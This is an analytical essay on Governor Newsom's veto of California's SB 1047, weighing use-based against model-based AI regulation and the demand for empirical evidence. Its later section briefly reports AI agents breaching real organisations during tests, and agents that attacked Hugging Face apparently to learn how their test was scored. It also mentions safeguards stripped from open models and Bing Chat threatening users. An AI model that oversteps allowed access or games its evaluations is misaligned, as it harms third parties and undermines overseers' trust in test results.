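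Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. They still want people to test models to find out what attackers can newly do, so that others can prepare. They argue against testing whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They also want outsiders to run the tests, because a developer gains nothing from discovering a misuse that it cannot prevent.

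Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents and bias. They also made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not discuss SB 1047 in the essay, and their argument only partly fits the bill. Their most persuasive example, a phishing email, was mostly outside the bill's scope because such an email would seldom lead to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Their pathogen example was clearly within it. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is close to their own advice to count only the risk that a model adds. The bill's required assessment before release could also have provided some of the early warning they wanted, though they would object to making the release depend on the result.

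The essay also supports Newsom less than its title suggests. It supports his premise that danger depends on context, but his examples, critical decisions and sensitive data, suggest an organisation using AI carelessly in its ordinary work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about deliberate attackers and students who cheat. They excluded people's reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice from their argument, and said that studying the models made sense in such cases.

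### Electric motors and computer chips

Andrew Ng's version is closer to Newsom's letter. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written after the state Senate passed the bill in May 2024, he credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications, not models. He compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders as well as bombs. He argued that legislators could instead work out how to make blenders safe and ban some kinds of munitions outright.

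Ng had been using the motor analogy since at least 2023, when he presented it to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in *Andrew Ng Statement*. His examples of applications that could cause significant harm were medical devices, loan underwriting, self-driving cars and social media. These are the high-risk settings and critical decisions that Newsom named in September 2024.

Ng therefore made the same objection as Newsom, that the risk arises from how AI is applied and the bill did not address this. By the test set out earlier, this is an adopted argument. Ng also argued, as Newsom did not, that no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause a disaster.

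Newsom could have heard the argument from many people besides Ng. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among those who opposed the bill partly because it targeted the development of models instead of harmful uses. The argument also had support from people with different attitudes to AI. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Ng is a pioneer of machine learning with a stake in several AI startups, while Narayanan is a cautious sceptic about the technology.

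In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, his response to the veto, Ng repeated his argument that the bill wrongly regulated technology instead of applications. But he quoted Newsom only on the need for evidence, not on the passage closest to that argument.

Ng's motor analogy fits the final bill less well than the version he criticized, which had a "hazardous capability" test that he thought would make developers liable for harm they could not prevent. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, and only against critical harms. Under an equivalent law, a motor maker would have to consider whether its product gave bomb makers something important that they could not get elsewhere, and nearly all motors would not.

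In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Brian Chau acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, especially by removing criminal liability, but wrote that it still punished AI research "instead of bad actors". He shared only part of Newsom's objection, since he did not ask the state to examine high-risk settings.

Timothy B. Lee published *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) in Understanding AI the day after the veto, too late to have influenced Newsom's letter. Lee asked readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who worries that computer chips will end up in remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras, and who requires chip makers to certify that each new chip poses no unreasonable risk. He wrote that this would not work because the same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a spy camera, so the danger depends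 on the design of the whole device. A regulator judging an AI product likewise has to know whether it can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person oversees its decisions.

Lee had been sceptical of rules for models long before this, on other grounds. In May 2023 he argued in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal to license the most powerful models was not ready. In Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won’t be easy* he worried that a fixed standard, such as "more powerful than GPT-4", would eventually cover small projects that could not afford a licence. The article he wrote about SB 1047 while it was pending was about open-weight models.

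The slogan of Lee's veto article was that regulation should focus on systems, not models. Howard had already urged lawmakers to do this in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June 2024. He thought that, because of technical details, the bill as then written would cover almost no large models, and that a version that did cover them would block the development of large open-source models altogether.

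Lee separated the question of what to regulate from how much to regulate. He accepted that SB 1047 was in some ways a light-touch bill, and that rules for finished products could easily be stricter and more burdensome. He said he shared some of Dean Ball's concerns about this.

### The case for rules on models

Ng and Lee argue that models should be left alone because they are general-purpose, but Zvi thinks they should be regulated for the same reason. He argues that once a sufficiently capable model exists, people can quickly turn it to almost any purpose, and its developer has little control over how they use it. A developer that has published the weights has no control and cannot recall the copies. The state can ban particular uses, but terrorists, hackers and rival governments will ignore the ban. Zvi also expects future models to act on their own, in which case there may be no human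 user to punish. He concludes that only developers can prevent the worst harms, unless the state intrudes massively on everyone else.

Newsom's three tests can miss dangerous uses of AI. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help spreading a pathogen may be at home, using no sensitive data and making no decision about anyone's loan or treatment. A rule for high-risk settings would apply to the local hospital but not to that person's use of the chatbot.

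A reader of Lee's article made a similar point about his analogy. The reader wrote that regulating finished systems is enough if AI will only be as dangerous as computer chips, but that if it may become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the state should treat its components more like fissile material, which governments control long before anybody builds a bomb. This seems right, and it means the chip analogy assumes an answer to the question that divided the two sides, how dangerous a model could become.

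In May, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He said that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the product or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

O'Keefe's position fits the examples best. Email scanners are a good defence against phishing partly because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they have had a couple of decades to improve. They improved while many attacks got through, each doing limited damage. Nobody could safely develop defences against an engineered pandemic this way. If a model really did supply the hard parts of making a weapon, a check before release would be far more useful than it is for phishing. The real dispute was whether any model could do so, and neither side could settle it in 2024. Newsom's objection is therefore a good reason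 not to make model size the basis of AI law in general, but a much weaker one against a bill limited to critical harms.

Newsom also did not have to choose between regulating uses and regulating models. The EU's AI Act does both, with rules for particular applications and duties for developers of general models. In an earlier letter, *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng praised the Act's treatment of applications such as sorting job applicants and predicting crime, but objected to its reporting requirements for model developers. SB 1047 would not have prevented California from passing laws about uses, and its duties were explicitly in addition to those under other laws.

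### Ball's warning about use-based rules

Dean Ball approved of the veto but disliked the alternative Newsom seemed to be proposing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* he described use-based regulation, in its extreme form, as government rules for every industrial use of AI. He thought this premature because businesses were still finding out what AI was good for. Ball cited the EU's AI Act, which Ng had partly praised, as one example of the wrong direction.

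A milder form would require businesses to assess the impact of any algorithm they used for "high-stakes" decisions. Ball objected that such terms expand until they cover nearly everything valuable. He pointed to "critical infrastructure", which in American policy includes highways and power plants, but also financial services, casinos and ballparks. Newsom's phrases "high-risk environments" and "critical decision-making" could expand in the same way, and his letter did not define them.

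Ball's evidence was a Newsom executive order that required companies bidding for state contracts to document how they used generative AI. On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball compared this to a grant application that asked applicants to list every way they used computers. A company that used AI throughout its work could hardly answer in full, and might decide to do the job on paper instead. The order was apparently the one from September 2023 that Newsom cited in his letter as the source of the state's careful work on risks to infrastructure.

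Ball added that innovation requires light rules for those who invent models, but also that ordinary businesses can use AI, and that a law that spared OpenAI but made every dentist and plumber fill in forms would fail to meet the second requirement.

Alan Rozenshtein disagreed, calling regulation by use "the only potential future". A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief already has a duty to make sure that the cases it cites exist. Rozenshtein thought regulators should go sector by sector, weighing costs and benefits, to find out what dentists and others needed.

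Ball answered by distinguishing use-based from conduct-based regulation, a distinction he admitted had not caught on with anyone else. Under use-based regulation, as he defines it, the government assumes AI needs new rules in every industry and writes them in advance. Under conduct-based regulation, it assumes existing law already sets reasonable standards for how people and companies should behave, and changes that law only when experience shows a gap. His example was malicious deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of a person. Some states already protected people's names and likenesses from such misuse, but others did not, and a narrow statute might be justified in those states.

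Given this distinction, Rozenshtein's lawyer is not really a counterexample, because a lawyer's duty to check citations existed before AI and applies whether a chatbot or a junior colleague invented the case. A use-based rule would instead make the lawyer register the chatbot or assess its risks before using it. In practice the distinction will often be unclear, because regulators can describe almost any new requirement as filling a gap.

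Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the bill's opponents had brought this danger on themselves. In a post that Zvi quoted, he wrote that they would regret rejecting the narrow approach, and he blamed the slogan that safety is not a model property. He expected California's next attempt to be a bill from hell shaped by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

Ball conceded that Hammond "isn't wrong that worse bills are possible", and had noticed the same political risk himself. More than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members had supported SB 1047 near the end, and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host sympathetic to the bill, had publicly asked whether its supporters should join with unions and others behind one large AI bill. Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency for the leading developers. SB 53, the successor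 that Newsom signed in 2025, was closer to the smaller measures Ball suggested than to the worse bill Hammond feared.

Zvi agreed with Ball about the paperwork but drew the opposite conclusion about SB 1047. He thought use-based rules would impose most of the costs that opponents had attributed to the bill, on far more people, while doing almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Ball thought that rules for every use and a broad law on frontier models were both mistakes.

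### The other AI bills Newsom signed

Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. Ball put the year's total at 17, by the governor's own count, and *California's AI Act Vetoed* put it at 19. The list Zvi reproduced from the governor's announcement shows what regulation Newsom accepted in practice.

| Bill | What it does | What brings the rule into play |
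|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Makes certain health care providers disclose when generative AI writes clinical messages to patients | A medical use |
| AB 2355 | Makes political committees disclose AI-generated or substantially altered material in their advertisements | A campaign use |
| AB 2655 | Makes online platforms with at least a million California users remove or label deceptive election content | Hosting the content |
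| AB 1836 | Forbids digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings without consent, with exceptions | Making or distributing the replica |
| AB 1831 | Extends child pornography law to material that AI has generated or altered | Conduct that was already criminal |
| AB 2013 | Makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data | Making a system publicly available in California |

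Most of these bills fit the argument in Newsom's letter because they address particular uses of AI and harms that people could already describe. AB 1831 also illustrates what Ball meant by conduct-based regulation, since it fills a gap in an existing law and places no requirements on people who use AI for other things. None of the six bills addresses critical harm. Another bill on the list, SB 896, ordered the state to analyse the threats that generative AI might pose, but did not require developers to reduce them.

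AB 2013 is the exception, which is awkward for Newsom. From January 2026 it requires developers to post a summary of the training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The summary must state who owns the data, whether any of it is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. The bill exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and those built for national defence and available only to a federal agency.

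Apart from these exemptions, AB 2013 applies whether or not a system works in a high-risk environment or makes critical decisions. A small company's recipe chatbot needs a summary just as a hospital's diagnostic chatbot does. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 applied to the most basic functions of large systems, but AB 2013 covers those of small systems too. It also covers open models, and Zvi expected that anyone who modified one would usually have to publish a summary as well.

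Newsom's best defence is that his letter objected to "stringent" standards, and writing a summary is much easier than testing a model for catastrophic risks and paying for an audit. On this reading, he objected to how demanding the duties were, not to whether they applied to a model or to a use. Zvi, however, thought the summary could prove costly, because a company that had to admit it had copied all of YouTube without permission would be much easier to sue.

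AB 2013 addressed training data, which some people thought SB 1047 had wrongly left out. In August, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained in *California SB 1047* that Wiener's bill had failed to address training data even in its original form, and that the technology lobby had since turned it from a watchdog into a lapdog. They run the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so on training data Newsom sided with people who wanted more regulation than SB 1047 offered.

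Newsom did not support every rule on how AI is used, and in 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots.

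## The objection that the bill lacked an empirical basis

Newsom's last objection to SB 1047 was that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He never defined the phrase. In a separate announcement, reported by Axios, he added only that the analysis would be science-based and cover the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

A trajectory runs into the future, so the natural reading is that Newsom wanted a forecast. This fits his remark in the same paragraph that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Yet elsewhere in the letter he wrote of "demonstrable risks", "actual threats" and "specific, known risks", which suggest harm that someone can already point to. A forecast could support a bill about catastrophes, but if Newsom wanted proof of harm, no such bill could satisfy him until a catastrophe had happened.

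### What the analysis would have to contain

To forecast whether models will become dangerous, researchers would have to test successive models on the same tasks, such as breaking into a network or working out why a bacterial culture keeps dying. They would compare the results with what a person can do using a search engine, plot them against time or training compute, extrapolate the trend, and say how far off the forecast might be. They would also have to estimate how much of an attack's difficulty comes from steps a model cannot help with, such as buying materials.

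Extrapolating the trend is hard because its shape depends on what researchers measure. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole attack in about 0.1% of attempts. If the model improves until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete about 35% of attempts. Counting only completed attacks will therefore show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though scoring each step would show steady improvement.

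*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this kind of point about language models, arguing that abilities which seem to appear suddenly often do so because of how researchers score them. In a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), cited the paper as having debunked claims of "emergent capabilities". But the paper did not show that the abilities were unreal. Its argument helps anyone attempting a trajectory analysis, because steady progress is easier to forecast than sudden leaps. It is less reassuring about the attack itself, since an attacker needs all ten steps.

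### The evidence in September 2024

No known model had reached the bill's threshold, so the evidence had to come from weaker models and from judgments about how models would develop.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had challenged Wiener in August on the bill's empirical basis, and Wiener (2024) presented his evidence in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He cited a Bloomberg report in which an expert who had tested a model intensively on biological weapons said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good", a comparison of only two points in time. Wiener also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a possible danger from their own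 models.

Anthropic had warned that serious misuse might be possible in "perhaps as little as 1-3 years" (quoted in Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, vice president of the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, cited a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking abilities. Gandhi also claimed that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. OpenAI's medium rating for o1, published about two weeks before the veto, also supported these concerns.

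Much of this was opinion, and some of it came from companies that might gain if people thought their products were powerful. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom that they were deeply concerned about severe risks from "the next generation of AI". This is also opinion, though from people who know the field well. Opponents could point to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which in July 2024 advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended monitoring them.

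The supporters had signs that dangerous abilities were improving, but no demonstration that any model had brought a mass-casualty attack within reach. In his reply to the veto, on the California State Senate's site, Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd" because some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. That is an argument from authority, and his August letter made a better case.

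### Three versions of the complaint

Dean Ball's email on Marginal Revolution was the most dismissive. His examples of "science fiction, codified in law" were models that commit crimes on their own, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, and model weights that "escape" from data centres. He did not argue that either was impossible or estimate how likely it was. The final bill set a far higher damage threshold but still covered models that commit crimes on their own.

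Industry groups made the same comparison. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Todd O'Boyle said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that the issue was whether large models would make this easier.

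The objection from Congress concerned evidence and priorities. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these "hypothetical existential risks" with "demonstrable" ones, namely misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and worker displacement. She wanted the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

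Wiener's best answer on priorities was that California passes bills one at a time. He listed nine others then before the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election material and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed several of those. He had a weaker answer to Lofgren's complaint that there were no standard tests yet to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. He cited a draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, and the commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul, and argued that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate.

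Newsom explicitly rejected something close to Ball's version of the objection. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." Both men thought the bill lacked sufficient evidence, but Newsom considered the danger serious, so he did not adopt Ball's argument. Andrew Ng's argument was closer to Newsom's, because he pointed to disagreement among leading researchers to question how much anyone knows.

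Lofgren came closest to Newsom's position. She too thought that the bill lacked a "sound evidentiary basis", and on the day of the veto she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that her letters had asked for a framework "based on empirical data". But she wanted the federal government to handle the issue, whereas Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

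### Eight words in common

Lofgren's letter and Newsom's also share the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren told Wiener that she supported AI governance for that purpose, and Newsom wrote that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance for it.

If the two had shared only the word "demonstrable", it would prove almost nothing, since lawyers and legislators use it routinely. Such overlaps can mean little. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and Newsom wrote that the technology was, but people have been saying that about computers for decades. Eight identical words in a row are less likely to be a coincidence, although "guard against" and "risks to public safety" are both stock phrases.

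Lofgren addressed that letter to Wiener, but on 15 August she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom, urging a veto. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a passage from the later letter that repeats her earlier sentence about "little scientific evidence" word for word. The later letter also made the point about infancy, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

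Most likely, either the drafter of the veto message had the congressional letters available, or both drafters took the phrase from a third document, perhaps a federal one. Neither would show that the letters persuaded Newsom, because the shared words appear in an example of good work done elsewhere, not in his objection to the bill, and staff often reuse convenient phrases after a decision is made. The shared words do suggest Congress rather than Substack as a source. Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World printed the House Democrats' line on "demonstrable AI risks" just below Newsom's call for "empirical evidence and science", but only after the veto.

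### Whether to wait for the evidence

Casper and his co-authors think that holding AI regulation to a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. They quote Newsom and Lofgren as members of a broad coalition that wants AI policy to meet such a standard.

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is incomplete, partly because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier for researchers to measure than others, and there is no record of harms that have never occurred. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and they say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings. A government that waits for more evidence is therefore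 still making a decision based on an incomplete record.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose a safety law costs five companies a total of $10 million a year. To break even by preventing a $500 million disaster, it must cut the yearly chance of one by two percentage points. For a pandemic that would cost $50 billion, a cut of one in 5,000 is enough. No testing programme could measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened, so a governor who insists on measuring it has in effect already decided against the law. The calculation leaves out losses from delayed products and unreleased open models, which opponents of SB 1047 thought were larger than the companies' direct costs.

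Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce information. They list 15 such rules.

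At least seven of the 15 had counterparts in SB 1047: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, shutdown procedures, publication with redactions, whistleblower protection, incident reports, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, which included the European Union, China and the United States, had a rule allowing that comparison. But SB 1047 also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is substantive regulation by their definition. By their reasoning, Newsom's objection had some force against the ban on release and very little against the reporting duties.

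The opposing camp's main statement is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and 14 others. They ask for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", and they themselves favour incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues call their milestones for researchers and policymakers "unworkably vague", and complain that five of the 17, including Li, a co-founder of World Labs, did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they don't make its argument wrong. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2025, with Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as additional authors, according to the reference list of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). By then Chayes, Cuéllar and Li were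 all advising Newsom.

The best answer to Casper and colleagues is that required evidence is only as good as the available tests. They cite a study by Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly measure its capability. A law that makes companies publish such scores may produce many documents and some unjustified reassurance. Casper and colleagues also blur the line between process and substance. They want companies to document dangers partly because courts can then use the documents against them. This would change what companies dare to build, and a company might respond by looking less hard for dangers. They also draw comparisons with tobacco and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay regulation, but in both cases the danger turned out to be real.

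This answer is a strong argument against compulsory testing but a weak one against incident reports and whistleblower protection, since an employee can report a stolen model without any science of evaluation. Lofgren and Eshoo drew the same distinction in their August letter, which they copied to Newsom. They opposed the bill for lack of evidence but supported its whistleblower clause and welcomed its public reporting duties, which they said would show more of the "true risks" of frontier systems.

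### Ball's case for transparency first

Ball came to a similar view. On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry" and said publishing the plans would also help clarify what reasonable care meant. He still thought people had done little that was particularly dangerous with open-weight language models, but he now described dangerous use as a worry some people had, without mentioning science fiction.

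Later in October 2024, he set out the proposal more fully in a *Time* article written with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was much more alarmed about AI than he was. They wanted the leading companies to tell the public when a model under development reached a major new capability, publish the goals they trained their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and protect whistleblowers.

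The argument for starting with disclosure is that a trajectory analysis needs data that only the laboratories have. They see a model's abilities months before outsiders do, and they know which tests went badly. Disclosure is a small burden if the dangers are imaginary, and it will help to show that they are, while evidence of real dangers will give the state grounds for stricter rules. Ball would probably disagree with Casper's group about that last step, because he wanted evidence of harm before the state went further and might not have accepted a forecast.

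Disclosure is also limited, even under Ball's plan, because a company can report only what it has looked for. SB 1047 addressed this by directing courts to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks.

### Evidence since the veto

Much more evidence is available now. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and that a malicious software package from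 one model had run on 15 systems. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was being scored.

None of these reports describes mass casualties or anything near $500 million of damage, and the 2025 finding on weapons was a precaution. But Ball had used models that break the law on their own as one of his two examples of science fiction, and by 2026 they were real, though on a smaller scale than the bill addressed. Eight California Democrats in Congress had told Newsom in 2024 that the evidence was slight, but in 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, Greg Casar of Texas and 18 other House Democrats wrote that advanced models pose "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American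 people", as Common Dreams reported.

How these facts came out supports the case for disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The breaches Anthropic disclosed at the end of July had happened in tests going back to April.

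## What the newsletters argued and the message left out or rejected

Dean Ball, Brian Chau and Andrew Ng gave most of their space to complaints that Newsom left out of his letter or disagreed with. They feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, that companies would stop releasing open-weight models, and that developers could go to prison for perjury. They also objected to the new regulator, the vague standards, the burden on startups, and the prospect of one state making rules for the whole country.

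By September some of these complaints were out of date, because Wiener had changed the bill substantially in June and again in August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the August changes. Calvin worked for a co-sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he describes the changes favourably, but the main ones match the final text.

### Liability for other people's misuse

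The version of the bill that Ball read in February pressed developers to certify, before training, that they could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning one that would make a catastrophe much easier to cause. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that nobody could honestly do so. In his example, a hacker with poor English tells a chatbot that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs an email asking all the staff to reset their passwords. Ball tried this on GPT-4, which wrote the email. The hacker would then only need to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. Whether the attack works depends on the plant's defences, which the developer cannot know. Ball asked whether Apple could make such a promise about a MacBook it had not yet built.

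Chau based the same complaint on the clause about models combined with other software, arguing in From the New World that a developer could be liable if someone sent a harmless, AI-written introduction along with a link to malware. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) also raised a problem of proof in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. An attack on a power plant might leave no record of what the attacker had asked the model, so a jury would have to guess how much harder the attack would have been without the model.

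The August amendments dealt with the easy examples. Calvin explained that under the amended bill, a developer would be liable only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm, and not if the attacker could have managed just as well without it. A password-reset email that any fluent writer could produce would probably not count. Someone would still have to prove how much the model had helped. Ball's harder example was that the amended bill counted "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He thought users could trick nearly any current model into doing that, depending on what "precise" meant.

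The amendments also delayed most of the penalties. In July, Anthropic had asked for a bill that held companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of policing them beforehand (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In August, Wiener tied the fines to actual harm or an imminent threat. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill. It overstated the change, however, in claiming that the attorney general could no longer sue before a critical harm was imminent, since court orders remained available. The change spared developers fines for bad paperwork, but it also meant that the fines would often follow a disaster somebody else had caused with the model, which was Ball's original objection.

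Ball had hoped that a developer's safety plan would largely settle whether the developer was liable. The final bill made the plan one factor among several, and he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he feared this would "in essence" be strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it did nothing wrong. That overstates the bill's effect, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would have had a defence. The strength of that defence would have depended on juries, and no jury had ever heard such a case.

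Brookings pointed out that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. If so, the bill added less new liability than Ball suggested. Brookings did not, however, include liability among the four subjects on which it found that opponents had misrepresented the bill. Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to stop states from going much beyond a presumption that the user is responsible, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. They did not want full immunity for developers.

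Newsom did not mention any of this. He came closest when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Chau had complained that the bill punished research instead of bad actors, by which he meant people who misuse AI. If Newsom meant the same people, he shared Chau's preference, but he could equally have meant reckless companies.

### Open-weight models

In May, Ball described the bill in Hyperdimensional as a catch-22 for anyone who wanted to publish a model's weights. A developer could sign the safety certification, then called a limited duty exemption, and risk prosecution over what users did. Or it could release the model without the exemption, but then had to be able to monitor users, suspend them and shut the model down, which a company can't do once it has published the weights.

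The legislature fixed this problem over the summer. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes the June changes, which limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than a quarter of the computing used to train it originally responsible for the result. An Assembly committee then proposed dropping the limited duty exemption. In August, a fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuning replaced the 25 percent rule.

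Some critics still wrote as if developers would have to shut down copies they did not control. Fei-Fei Li argued that the "kill switch" would kill open-source AI. Brookings judged this point ambiguous. The June text limited the shutdown duty to copies, modified or not, that the developer controlled, but elsewhere it still applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit. The August amendments added the limit there, so Li's claim was arguable when she made it but wrong by September.

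The amendments also never resolved the legal risk to developers of open models. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find a developer careless for publishing a dangerous model without restrictions, even if the developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Ball called the result "a kind of purgatory for open models". He expected the state to use developers' yearly compliance statements against them, because anyone publishing weights would have to admit each year that its protections could fail. He added that making a model hard to misuse after fine-tuning might make it worse at everything else, and that the bill did not say how much quality a developer had to give up.

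Zvi had the opposite complaint about the same feature. He thought the shutdown duty existed so that a dangerous model could be switched off, and that exempting models nobody could switch off defeated that purpose.

Open-weight models were therefore still under debate when Newsom wrote his letter. Ng praised the veto as a victory for open source. Newsom had spoken about open source in public that month but did not mention it in the letter.

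### Perjury

The complaint about prison was the most alarming and had the least basis in the bill. Ball wrote in February that whoever signed the paperwork would be guilty of a felony if they turned out to be wrong about a model's safety. But as Brookings explained, perjury under California law requires someone to willfully state as true something they know to be false, so an honest mistake does not qualify. Ng seems to have known this, since in *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* he suggested relying on expert advice to show that a developer "had no intent to lie".

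Ball made a more careful argument in May, based on the proposed Frontier Model Division's authority to draft jury instructions. The instructions had to take account of how rigorous a developer's safety plan was, how it compared with other companies' plans, and how well the developer had investigated the risks. Ball thought this gave the regulator broad power to define perjury. But these factors concern how careful a developer was, not whether it lied, so they suit a negligence case much better. In the final bill, similar factors help a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

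Ball and Chau both cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had warned of higher incarceration costs. According to From the New World, the committee put the cost to counties at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The warning shows that the committee thought the clause might send some people to jail, but not that it thought they would be jailed for honest errors. Brookings accepted that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause.

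The August amendments removed the bill's perjury clause, so Newsom had no reason to mention it. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* noted that AI companies had been warning loudly that startup founders could be jailed. Chau wrote that the bill would still fine developers enough to bankrupt any individual or small company.

### The regulator and its standards

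The early bill let the Frontier Model Division charge developers fees to pay for its work. Ball guessed that the division would start with dozens of staff and that submitting a certification might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ng objected that the division's five-person board would be an easy target for lobbyists and could change the threshold at which fine-tuning a model brought a team under its oversight, so that even a small team might have to hire an auditor.

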